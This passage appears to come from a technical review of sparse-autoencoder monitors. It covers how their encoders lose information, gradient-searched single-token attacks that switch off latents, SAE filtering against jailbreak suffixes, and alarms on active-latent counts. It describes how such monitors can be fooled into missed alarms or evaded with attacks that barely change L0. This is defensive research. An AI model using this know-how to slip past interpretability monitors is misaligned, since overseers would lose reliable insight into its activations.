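An SAE encoder would lose some information even if it had learned every feature direction correctly. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as a fast approximation to sparse coding. Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each input, whereas an SAE learns one function that approximates all the solutions. The difference in quality, called the amortisation gap, disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

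O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap cannot vanish for an encoder consisting of a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, even where compressed sensing guarantees recovery. For a ReLU encoder, the reason takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose the encoder returned the exact strengths for every pair of active features.
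2. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active, latent $j$ must equal $a_j$ whatever the value of $a_i$. Its encoder direction must therefore satisfy $u_j \cdot w_j = 1$ and $u_j \cdot w_i = 0$.
3. This has to hold for every $i$ other than $j$, so each feature needs a readout direction perpendicular to all the other features.
4. That is possible only if the feature directions are linearly independent, which requires $n \leq d$.

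The theorem concerns exact feature strengths and does not quantify the gap. A monitor only has to detect whether a feature is present, and a simple readout can do that reliably when few features are active.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of three active features disappear from the encoder's output. The features are 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A ReLU encoder that uses the features' own directions and no bias returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

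Two separate losses produce this result. The first occurs in compression, which maps $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ to the same activation vector. Given that vector, a sparse optimiser would still return $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, with the first two features active. The second loss occurs in the encoder, which misses the second feature because interference from the first feature cancels it.

An iterative method can recover it with the same directions. Starting from $a = 0$, it repeats the step

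$$a \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; a + \eta\, W^\top (h - Wa)\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The bracket $h - Wa$ is the part of the activation vector that the current estimate does not yet explain. In the first round nothing has been explained, so the method projects $h$ onto every direction and sets negative values to zero, exactly as the one-pass encoder does. With $\eta = 2/3$, the estimates are:

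| Round | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

The method detects feature 2 in the second round, after subtracting part of feature 1 has removed some of the interference. A one-pass encoder cannot make this correction.

Training an SAE for longer may not solve the problem. Cui and colleagues proved that when feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the encoder in the example already has the lowest possible reconstruction error. It recovers the true features only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every input has at most one active feature. On denser inputs, the latents can even rank the features in the wrong order. In another of their examples, features with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce latents of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, because the second and third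 features point in opposite directions and partly cancel. A monitor that reported only the strongest latent would report the first feature, although the second is the strongest. The analysis leaves out biases and sparsity penalties, which practical SAEs often have.

### Learned directions can be the larger problem

If the argument so far is right, replacing an SAE's encoder with an iterative method should make a monitor more accurate. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic data and found that the change usually made little difference, because the SAEs had learned the wrong directions.

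The paper distinguishes linear representation, in which features are stored as a weighted sum of directions, from linear accessibility, in which a linear map can read them back. Linear accessibility requires a much wider layer than recovering the features by sparse optimisation. In the paper's main experiments, ten features were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Each method's score was the correlation between the true strengths and the best-matching latents, where 1 is perfect.

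| Feature directions | Method of finding the strengths | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The true ones | Iterative | 0.95 or more |
| Learned by classical dictionary learning | Iterative | About 0.75 to 0.95, falling to 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| Learned by an SAE | Iterative | Mostly about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | The SAE's own encoder | About 0.15 to 0.4 |

The first row supports the theory. With the true directions, the iterative method succeeded almost completely once $d$ exceeded about $2k\ln(n/k)$. If the same rule holds for the example layer, the iterative method can handle about 400 active features there, compared with 55 for the simple readout.

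An exception in the third row also fits the theory. With 100 features, TopK SAEs learned fairly accurate directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones. The iterative method scored about 0.87 with those directions, while the TopK encoder scored only about 0.35 to 0.45 in a separate experiment of the same size. A better encoder seems to help when the directions are good. O'Neill and colleagues also found that more powerful encoders brought substantial gains with little extra computation, though mostly in tests with 16 features in eight dimensions.

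In larger synthetic problems, the SAEs activated mostly the wrong latents even on ordinary inputs. With 5,000 features, ten of them active on each input, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, only about one of them correct. A JumpReLU SAE activated about 300, with one or two correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number, but on average fewer than one was correct. SAEs for language models may do better, because they train on far more data. In the experiments that varied the number of features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training inputs, so with 5,000 features, each feature was active on only about ten inputs. Their test with more data covered only 100 features.

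A more powerful one-pass encoder can also fail on combinations of features that were absent from its training data. In a small example with three features, an encoder with an added layer was nearly perfect on the pairs it had seen in training, but it mistook every input with the one missing pair for one of the familiar pairs. This is a serious weakness because an attacker can choose unfamiliar combinations even without increasing $k$.

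### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how easily changes to a text can alter SAE latents in real language models. They tested JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and TopK SAEs on Llama 3 8B. The texts were 5 to 30 tokens long and included harmful instructions, news headlines and film reviews. Each attack replaced one token or added one at the end, using a gradient-guided search to choose the token.

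To compare two texts, they calculated what share of the strongest latents the texts had in common. For each attack, they averaged the results over every position in the text, not just the most vulnerable one. The main results, for harmful instructions given to Gemma 2 9B, are below. The last row covers all five SAEs that they tested with synonyms.

| Change to the text | Effect on the latents |
|---|---|
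| One token chosen to make the latents as different as possible | Overlap with the original text fell to about 20–30% |
| One token chosen to imitate an unrelated text | Overlap with that text nearly doubled |
| One token chosen to switch a particular latent | Worked for over 60% of selected latents, and about 90% when turning one off |
| One token chosen to turn on the latents least active on the original | Consistently failed, probably because many of them never fire |
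| One word replaced by a synonym, without a search | Overlap with the original stayed at 66–73%, and no selected latent switched |

Turning off a selected latent corresponds to a missed alarm. The difference between about 90 per cent success with chosen tokens and none with synonyms resembles the gap between worst-case and typical-case guarantees. Someone who tested a monitor only with synonyms would conclude that its individual latents were stable.

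Attacks also worked at other layers, and some of their effect carried over to other models. In deeper layers, it was harder to imitate a particular text but easier to disrupt the original latents. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single GPU and expect more computing power would make the attacks stronger.

The study does not show that interference caused these changes. It does not report whether the attacks increased the number of active latents, and they could not have done so on the TopK SAEs, which fix that number. A new token can also change the latents by introducing its own features or changing what the model attends to. Replacing one token in a five-token headline changes a fifth of the text, so some change in the latents would be correct.

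To check whether the meaning survived the attacks, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the model's activations to recognise each text's general subject, such as whether an instruction was harmful. The attacks raised the share of texts the classifiers missed by at most 4.5 percentage points. For harmful instructions, the increase was 2.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B and zero on Llama. They conclude that the attacks left the model's representations largely unchanged. This holds for the subjects they tested, but a classifier uses only one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a latent may represent something much more specific than the general subject.

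### Attacks that survive reconstruction

If an attack worked through parts of the activation vector that an SAE could not represent, replacing the vector with the SAE's reconstruction should remove the attack. Stevinson and colleagues tried this on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They inserted one SAE at a time, each with 49,152 latents for 768 dimensions, and passed its reconstruction to the next layer.

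The experiment started with images that CLIP classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards, with pixel changes of at most 0.02. The control was the same images with random noise added. The table gives the share of images that CLIP classified correctly.

| Input | Without an SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
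| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Almost all the attacks still worked. The SAE at layer 11 restored 11 per cent of the attacked images, but it also made CLIP misclassify 14 per cent of the originals. The SAE may be filtering out a little of the attack or just discarding detail.

The latents therefore retain enough of the attack to mislead the rest of the network, at least in the first three layers. This could help a monitor, because the damage is visible in the latents rather than hidden in the reconstruction error. But a monitor that treats the latents as an accurate description of the image would be as wrong as the classifier. Stevinson and colleagues did not build a detector, so the test does not show whether one could distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones.

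The result is also weak evidence about sparse features. In some of the SAEs for the same model, each image activated thousands of latents above a low cut-off, more than the layer's 768 dimensions. An SAE with that many active latents can reproduce almost any vector, including one that contains an attack, without identifying the features behind it.

### SAE monitors and linear probes

The main alternative to an SAE monitor is a linear probe, which consists of a projection and a threshold. Researchers fit the probe directly to labelled examples of the concept they want to detect. Where both are available, probes have usually been at least as accurate as SAE monitors.

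Shi and colleagues report two large comparisons. Wu and colleagues tested detectors for 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and several methods that learn from labelled examples, including linear probes, outperformed SAE latents. The SAE for the smaller model was trained on a different version of that model than the one they tested, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that might favour SAEs, such as few examples, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. Classifiers that used the latents outperformed those that didn't on some datasets, but did worse on average in every condition.

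Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared classifiers on eight text-classification tasks in Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers given all the latents of a TopK SAE averaged 94.6 per cent accuracy and did worse on seven of the eight tasks than those given the raw activations, which averaged 95.6. Iterative sparse coding, with directions from classical dictionary learning, averaged 95.8. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the SAE and the raw activations tied at 92.2 per cent.

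None of these comparisons involved an attack. The classifiers of Li and colleagues provide some evidence on attacked text, where they held up far better than individual latents. But the search chose tokens to change the latents, not to fool the classifiers. A probe is also a linear readout, so an attacker who targeted it directly could exploit the same kind of aligned interference.

Probes can fail badly on unfamiliar combinations too. Suppose a probe has to detect when red exceeds 1/2 in the three-colour example, and its training data pair red with green and green with blue, but never red with blue. Projecting onto the direction $(1,\, 1/\sqrt3)$ gives the exact strength of red on the first pair and never a positive number on the second, so the probe makes no errors in training. On red with blue, the same projection gives

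$$r - b$$

where $r$ and $b$ are the strengths of red and blue. Red at full strength with blue at 0.6 reads 0.4, and the probe stays silent. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misses three-quarters of the inputs on which red exceeds 1/2. It never raises a false alarm on this pair. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the same one-sided error for a range of angles between the directions. A sparse method that allows at most two active colours would read all three pairs correctly.

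SAEs still have one clear advantage in that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to label. Shi and colleagues cite latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to respond to deception, power-seeking and flaws in code. Those examples showed that an SAE can find candidates for a monitor, but the researchers did not measure how reliably the latents would detect anything.

### Accuracy as the number of active features rises

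None of these studies measured how the accuracy of a fixed SAE monitor changes with $k$, and the monitoring and robustness sections of the survey by Shi and colleagues cite no such measurement. The figures for 200 active features are therefore calculations for an idealised SAE.

The closest experiment is a synthetic one by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who varied the number of active features, $k$, out of 1,000 and tested how well each method detected one feature in unfamiliar combinations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best single SAE latent's score fell towards 0.5 as $k$ rose. A linear probe's score fell from 0.97 to 0.88, and the score of the iterative method with the true directions stayed near 1.

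However, the experiment used a new SAE for each value of $k$ and a wider layer as $k$ increased. It therefore shows that SAEs learn less useful latents from denser data, but it doesn't test how an existing monitor responds to a denser input from an attacker. To test that, researchers could train one SAE on synthetic data with ten active features, freeze it and its alarm threshold, and then run it on data with 20, 40 and 80 active features.

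## Defences against interference and their costs

### Less overlap in the model

The surest way to prevent interference is to give every feature its own perpendicular direction. The example layer would then need 65,536 dimensions instead of 4,096, and a weight matrix connecting two such layers would have 256 times as many entries. If the layer stayed at 4,096 dimensions, it could represent only one-sixteenth of the features.

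Even a partial defence requires a much larger model. If the model were four times as wide but had the same number of features, an attacker would need about 18 full-strength features instead of nine to make a silent feature fire. A small change spread over all the features would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. The weight matrices would be 16 times as large.

Gorton and Lewis describe superposition as a way for a network to simulate a much larger sparse one. They argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, making a network robust means giving up the benefit of simulating a larger one, which would help explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. More training data would not remove the conflict. Elhage and colleagues note that even with unlimited sparse data, the best solution may still use superposition.

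A training penalty can push feature directions towards right angles without changing the layer's width. Such penalties usually target the average squared overlap, which is already close to its minimum for random directions. Penalising the largest overlaps would do more against an attacker who activates a few strong features. It would hardly affect an attack that changes every feature slightly, because that attack depends on the sum of the squared overlaps.

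Protecting only a few important features uses much less capacity. Stevinson and colleagues protected one class in a toy network by keeping its direction perpendicular to the rest. If the example layer reserved 100 dimensions for 100 safety features, the other features would go from 16 per dimension to 16.4. However, the designer would have to know the safety features in advance, and the protection is complete only if the network compares each safety feature with a fixed threshold. If it compares a protected class's score with an unprotected one's, an attacker can still lower the unprotected score through interference.

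In adversarial training, the training process determines which features the network drops. In Elimadi's toy experiment, the network dropped 70 of its 100 features, but those 70 accounted for only 0.26 per cent of the average squared strength of the input. A network can therefore lose most of its features with almost no increase in average error, and the effect becomes apparent only in a task that needs the weak features it dropped.

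Spare width may reduce this cost. Bereska and colleagues found that wide networks gained features under adversarial training, and suggest that robustness without loss of capability may require room for these extra features. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether overlap can be reduced at a fixed capacity without hurting performance, since widening a network changes both its capacity and its overlaps.

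### Filtering activations through an SAE

An operator can also replace one layer's activation vector with an SAE's reconstruction of it, without changing the model's weights. The later layers then receive only what the latents can express. In April 2026, Saiyed and colleagues tested this filter against suffixes that a gradient-guided search had optimised on the unfiltered model. Without the filter, the suffixes succeeded on 77.3 per cent of about 218 harmful requests to Gemma-2 9B and 49.5 per cent of those to Llama-3.1-8B.

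Sparser SAEs blocked more of the transferred suffixes. These are the success rates on Gemma-2 9B with the filter at layer 20:

| L0 of the SAE | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (%) | 0.9 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

Early layers worked best, although the trend was not perfectly regular:

| Layer of the filter | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
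| Attack success (%) | 0.9 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 8.1 | 51.4 |

On Llama, the attack success rate was 0.5 per cent with 32 or 64 active latents and 2.3 per cent with 128 or 256. It stayed below 1 per cent for filters at layers 3 to 19 and rose to 6–7.3 per cent at layers 23 and 27. The choice of SAE mattered as much as the layer. A different SAE at layer 19 of the same model let 22.5 per cent of the attacks through.

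How filtering affects ordinary use is largely unknown, because Saiyed and colleagues did not run a general benchmark. They measured clean behaviour by how often the model complied with harmful requests that had no suffix. Filtering Llama late, at layer 27, damaged the model's own refusals, raising compliance from 18.8 to 23.9 per cent. On Gemma, compliance was 12.2 per cent with the filter at layer 5. They count this as a side effect of filtering so early, although the unfiltered model complied more often, at 29.6 per cent.

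Neither figure measures whether the model remained useful, and a model too damaged to write a coherent answer would also resist every jailbreak. Assogba and colleagues used SAE latents to correct activations instead of filtering them. They did measure usefulness, and found that strong settings made answers nearly unreadable.

### Removing interference or obstructing the search

The filter could work by removing interference that the suffix creates, or by making effective suffixes harder to find. Saiyed and colleagues also let the attacker optimise suffixes against the filtered model, which helps to distinguish between these explanations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

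| Model | Unfiltered, own suffix | Filtered, no suffix | Filtered, suffix from unfiltered model | Filtered, own suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

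On Gemma 2 9B, an attacker who knew about the filter raised the attack success rate from 9.2 to 38.1 per cent. Much of the filter's apparent protection there worked only against suffixes tuned to a slightly different model.

The Llama results suggest that filtering obstructed the search for adversarial suffixes. On the filtered models, suffixes optimised against those models did worse than suffixes taken from the unfiltered ones, and worse than no suffix. The search therefore missed better attacks.

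When the filter was added to Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between successive gradients in the attack's search rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and the attack's loss was 31 per cent higher. Saiyed and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but they argue that the filter does not hide the gradient, since gradients can pass through the SAE. However, gradients pass only through active latents, and at least 98 per cent of the latents in the Gemma SAEs are inactive. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem in their toy networks.

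A longer search seems to overcome some of the stagnation. When Saiyed and colleagues tripled the number of search steps on 50 prompts, the success rate of suffixes optimised on the filtered Llama and tested on the unfiltered model rose from 24 to 64 per cent. They do not report how well the longer search worked against the filtered model.

The filter halved the median success rate of one attack that uses no gradients, from 19.35 to 9.7 per cent. But the attack was too weak to be a good test. On the unfiltered models, requests with its suffixes succeeded less often on average than plain requests (20.4 against 30.9 per cent). Against 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, the filter's benefit depended on the grader. One automatic grader recorded a fall in the success rate from 23.2 to 16.0 per cent, another a fall from 44.8 to 41.4 per cent, and a third no improvement.

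Saiyed and colleagues also found that successful suffixes shared far more latents with each other than with random text (average overlap scores of 0.36 versus 0.09). They infer that attacks converge on a common set of features. However, random texts shared almost as many latents with one another (0.33), so the similarity is not specific to attacks.

The study lacks a control that adds random noise as large as the SAE's reconstruction error. If the noise blocked the transferred suffixes as well as the SAE does, sparse features would have little to do with the effect. For now, at least for Llama, the results favour the explanation that the SAE disrupts the attack's optimisation over the explanation that it removes interference.

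### Better readouts

Iterative sparse coding can handle several times as many random active features as a single projection can. It would also defeat the nine-feature attack, because the nine features account for the activation vector without the target feature.

Each round compares the vector with all 65,536 directions, which takes about 268 million multiplications. Thirty rounds at one layer would take about as much computation as running Llama 3 8B on one token. If only the monitor used this readout, the model's later layers would remain as vulnerable as before.

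No readout can stop the attack that changes every feature slightly. Suppose the directions form a tight frame and the attacker changes each feature $i$ other than the target $j$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot w_j$. For a total change $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$, the activation vector moves by

$$W\delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac nd - 1}\;\, w_j$$

This is exactly how the vector would move if the target feature itself became active. In the example layer, a change of length 0.13 looks the same as the target at half strength. Basis pursuit would also choose the target, because its strength of 0.5 is much smaller than the sum of the absolute values of the attacker's many changes, which is about 26. The only protection is to have fewer features per dimension or earlier layers that prevent such changes.

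### Robustness certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer on a given input. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) derives one for a linear classifier that works on sparse codes. The encoder that produces these codes solves the noise-tolerant form of basis pursuit, where a larger $\lambda$ allows more mismatch but gives a smaller sum of absolute strengths.

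Let $r = h - Wa$ be the part of $h$ that the solution leaves unexplained. Every active feature satisfies $|w_i \cdot r| = \lambda$, and every silent feature satisfies $|w_i \cdot r| \le \lambda$. A feature's slack is $\lambda - |w_i \cdot r|$, which measures how far it is from becoming active. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ is the smallest slack among the features that remain after setting aside the $s$ features with the least slack. A large gap means that all the remaining features are silent and far from becoming active.

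A change to $h$ of length $\nu$ reduces any slack by at most $2\nu$. If $\tau_s$ is larger than that, the codes before and after the attack use only the same $s$ features, and their difference is limited. The classifier keeps its answer if

$$\nu \leq \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\; \frac{\rho\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c}\right\}$$

Here $\rho$ is the lead of the winning class over the runner-up, and $c$ is the largest distance between the weights of two classes. The constant $\eta_s$ measures how much $W$ can distort the length of a code with $s$ active features.

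Raising $\lambda$ to widen the gap makes the encoder less accurate, as a small example shows. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1, and its largest overlap with any other feature is 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the encoder returns 0.8 and the smallest slack among the silent features is 0.1, so the first condition allows a change of 0.05. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles the allowed change to 0.1, but the encoder then returns only 0.6 and misses any feature weaker than 0.4. The condition can never certify a change larger than $\lambda/2$.

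Sulam and colleagues certified about as many correct answers on 200 handwritten digits as randomised smoothing did, which classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote. Their certificate needs no noise and is quick to compute, but their model was shallow and computed only a single sparse code from the pixels.

Computing $\eta_s$ exactly is generally impractical, so the usable certificate replaces it with the largest sum of $s - 1$ absolute overlaps with any one feature. In the example layer, this sum reaches 1 at around 15 features, after which the certificate guarantees nothing. Ivanitskiy and colleagues later derived the exact worst-case limit for the ReLU readout, also by sorting overlaps.

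Both results assume that the feature directions are known. In later synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, SAEs often learned the wrong directions. In those cases, a certificate would guarantee only that a meaningless code is stable.

### Alarms on L0 and reconstruction error

An operator could flag any input that activates an unusual number of latents, rather than try to prevent misfires. We can estimate how well this might work from the ResNet18 counts that Gorton and Lewis published. They give the standard error of each average over 100,000 images, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 316$ gives the standard deviation across individual images.

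In the last stage, the standard deviation for clean images is 21.5 latents. PGD raises the average by more than ten times that amount, and FGSM by only a tenth of it. The table shows how many attacked images an alarm would catch if it also flagged 1 per cent of clean images, assuming roughly normal distributions.

| Part of the network | FGSM caught | PGD caught |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 9% | 2% |
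| Stage 1 | 7% | 2% |
| Stage 2 | 0.2% | 4% |
| Stage 3 | 0.5% | 69% |
| Stage 4 | 0.9% | Over 99.9% |

FGSM raises L0 (the number of active latents) in the early layers, but not beyond the range of ordinary images. Catching half of the FGSM images in stage 1 would mean also flagging 6 per cent of clean ones. The attackers also didn't try to avoid detection, and a PGD search could try to do so by penalising L0.

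Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may be too high. If a service receives a million images and 100 are attacks, the alarm flags about 10,000 harmless images. The problem is worse for long texts because the monitor checks every token. If a text has 1,000 independent tokens and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, almost every harmless text would trigger an alarm. Limiting false alarms to 1 per cent of texts would require a threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, instead of 2.3.

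Unusual text also activates more latents. In an experiment by Suresh and colleagues, typos raised the number by nearly 30 per cent. If the number per token rose by the same proportion, and varied as much as it does in the last stage of ResNet18, an alarm set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary tokens would flag about 28 per cent of tokens in the unusual text.

Aligned interference may hardly change the number of active latents. In the example layer, the nine-feature attack adds ten latents, including the target, to the usual 55. If the count had the same relative spread as in ResNet18, the alarm would catch this attack about 10 per cent of the time, and an attacker could avoid detection by also removing nine ordinary features. The attack that changes every feature slightly adds only one latent, the target.

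A TopK SAE keeps L0 fixed, so the alarm would have to use reconstruction error. This should detect dense overload, because the encoder has to leave out most of the extra features. It would miss the attack that imitates a single feature, since the SAE can reconstruct that feature well.

Reconstruction error is also high on some ordinary text, and a larger SAE may not solve the problem. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs reconstruct mostly the same contexts poorly as smaller ones do. In the same study, a linear prediction from the activation vector explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the squared error, so an alarm could respond only to error above the predicted amount. The remaining spread would be 22 to 55 per cent of the original, which would allow a tighter threshold. Nobody seems to have tested such an alarm under attack.

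### Guarantees about what an interpretation leaves out

Every monitor ignores part of the activation vector, and an attacker can exploit that part. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the damage with ideas from renormalisation, a framework in physics for replacing a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. The method would take a set of features, a cutoff between coarse and fine detail, a behaviour to predict and a permitted error. It would return a smaller set of features and a bound on the influence of everything discarded.

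They want a property they call separation of scales, which means that once the coarse description is fixed, no perturbation confined to the part it discards can change the chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. They would ideally like a strict version, but think a probabilistic one is reasonably achievable. The difference is crucial against an attacker, because a bound that holds with high probability on ordinary data may not hold on inputs the attacker chooses.

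For a single linear readout $r$, the strict bound is easy to write down. If $S$ is the set of features that the description keeps, and an attacker changes the strengths of the others by a total length of $\varepsilon$, the readout moves by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i\notin S}(r\cdot w_i)^2}$$

In the example layer, this is about $4\varepsilon$ if $r$ has length one and $S$ contains only a few features. Tens of thousands of discarded features can therefore matter together even if each is negligible alone. A useful guarantee would need the correct feature directions, a limit on how far any real input can change the discarded features, and a way to stop the bound growing from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers could increase an error by 50%, the final bound would be over 400,000 times the initial one.

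The cutoff also has to reflect a component's influence on behaviour, not just its size. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on a component that accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a language model's concept vectors. Swapping this component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent. Discarding the component because of its low variance would have removed most of the vectors' influence on the output.

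Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous separation of scales to appear first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They suggest checking for it by perturbing the discarded directions and measuring the change in behaviour. Random perturbations would make the check far too easy to pass, so the experimenter would have to search for the most damaging perturbation.
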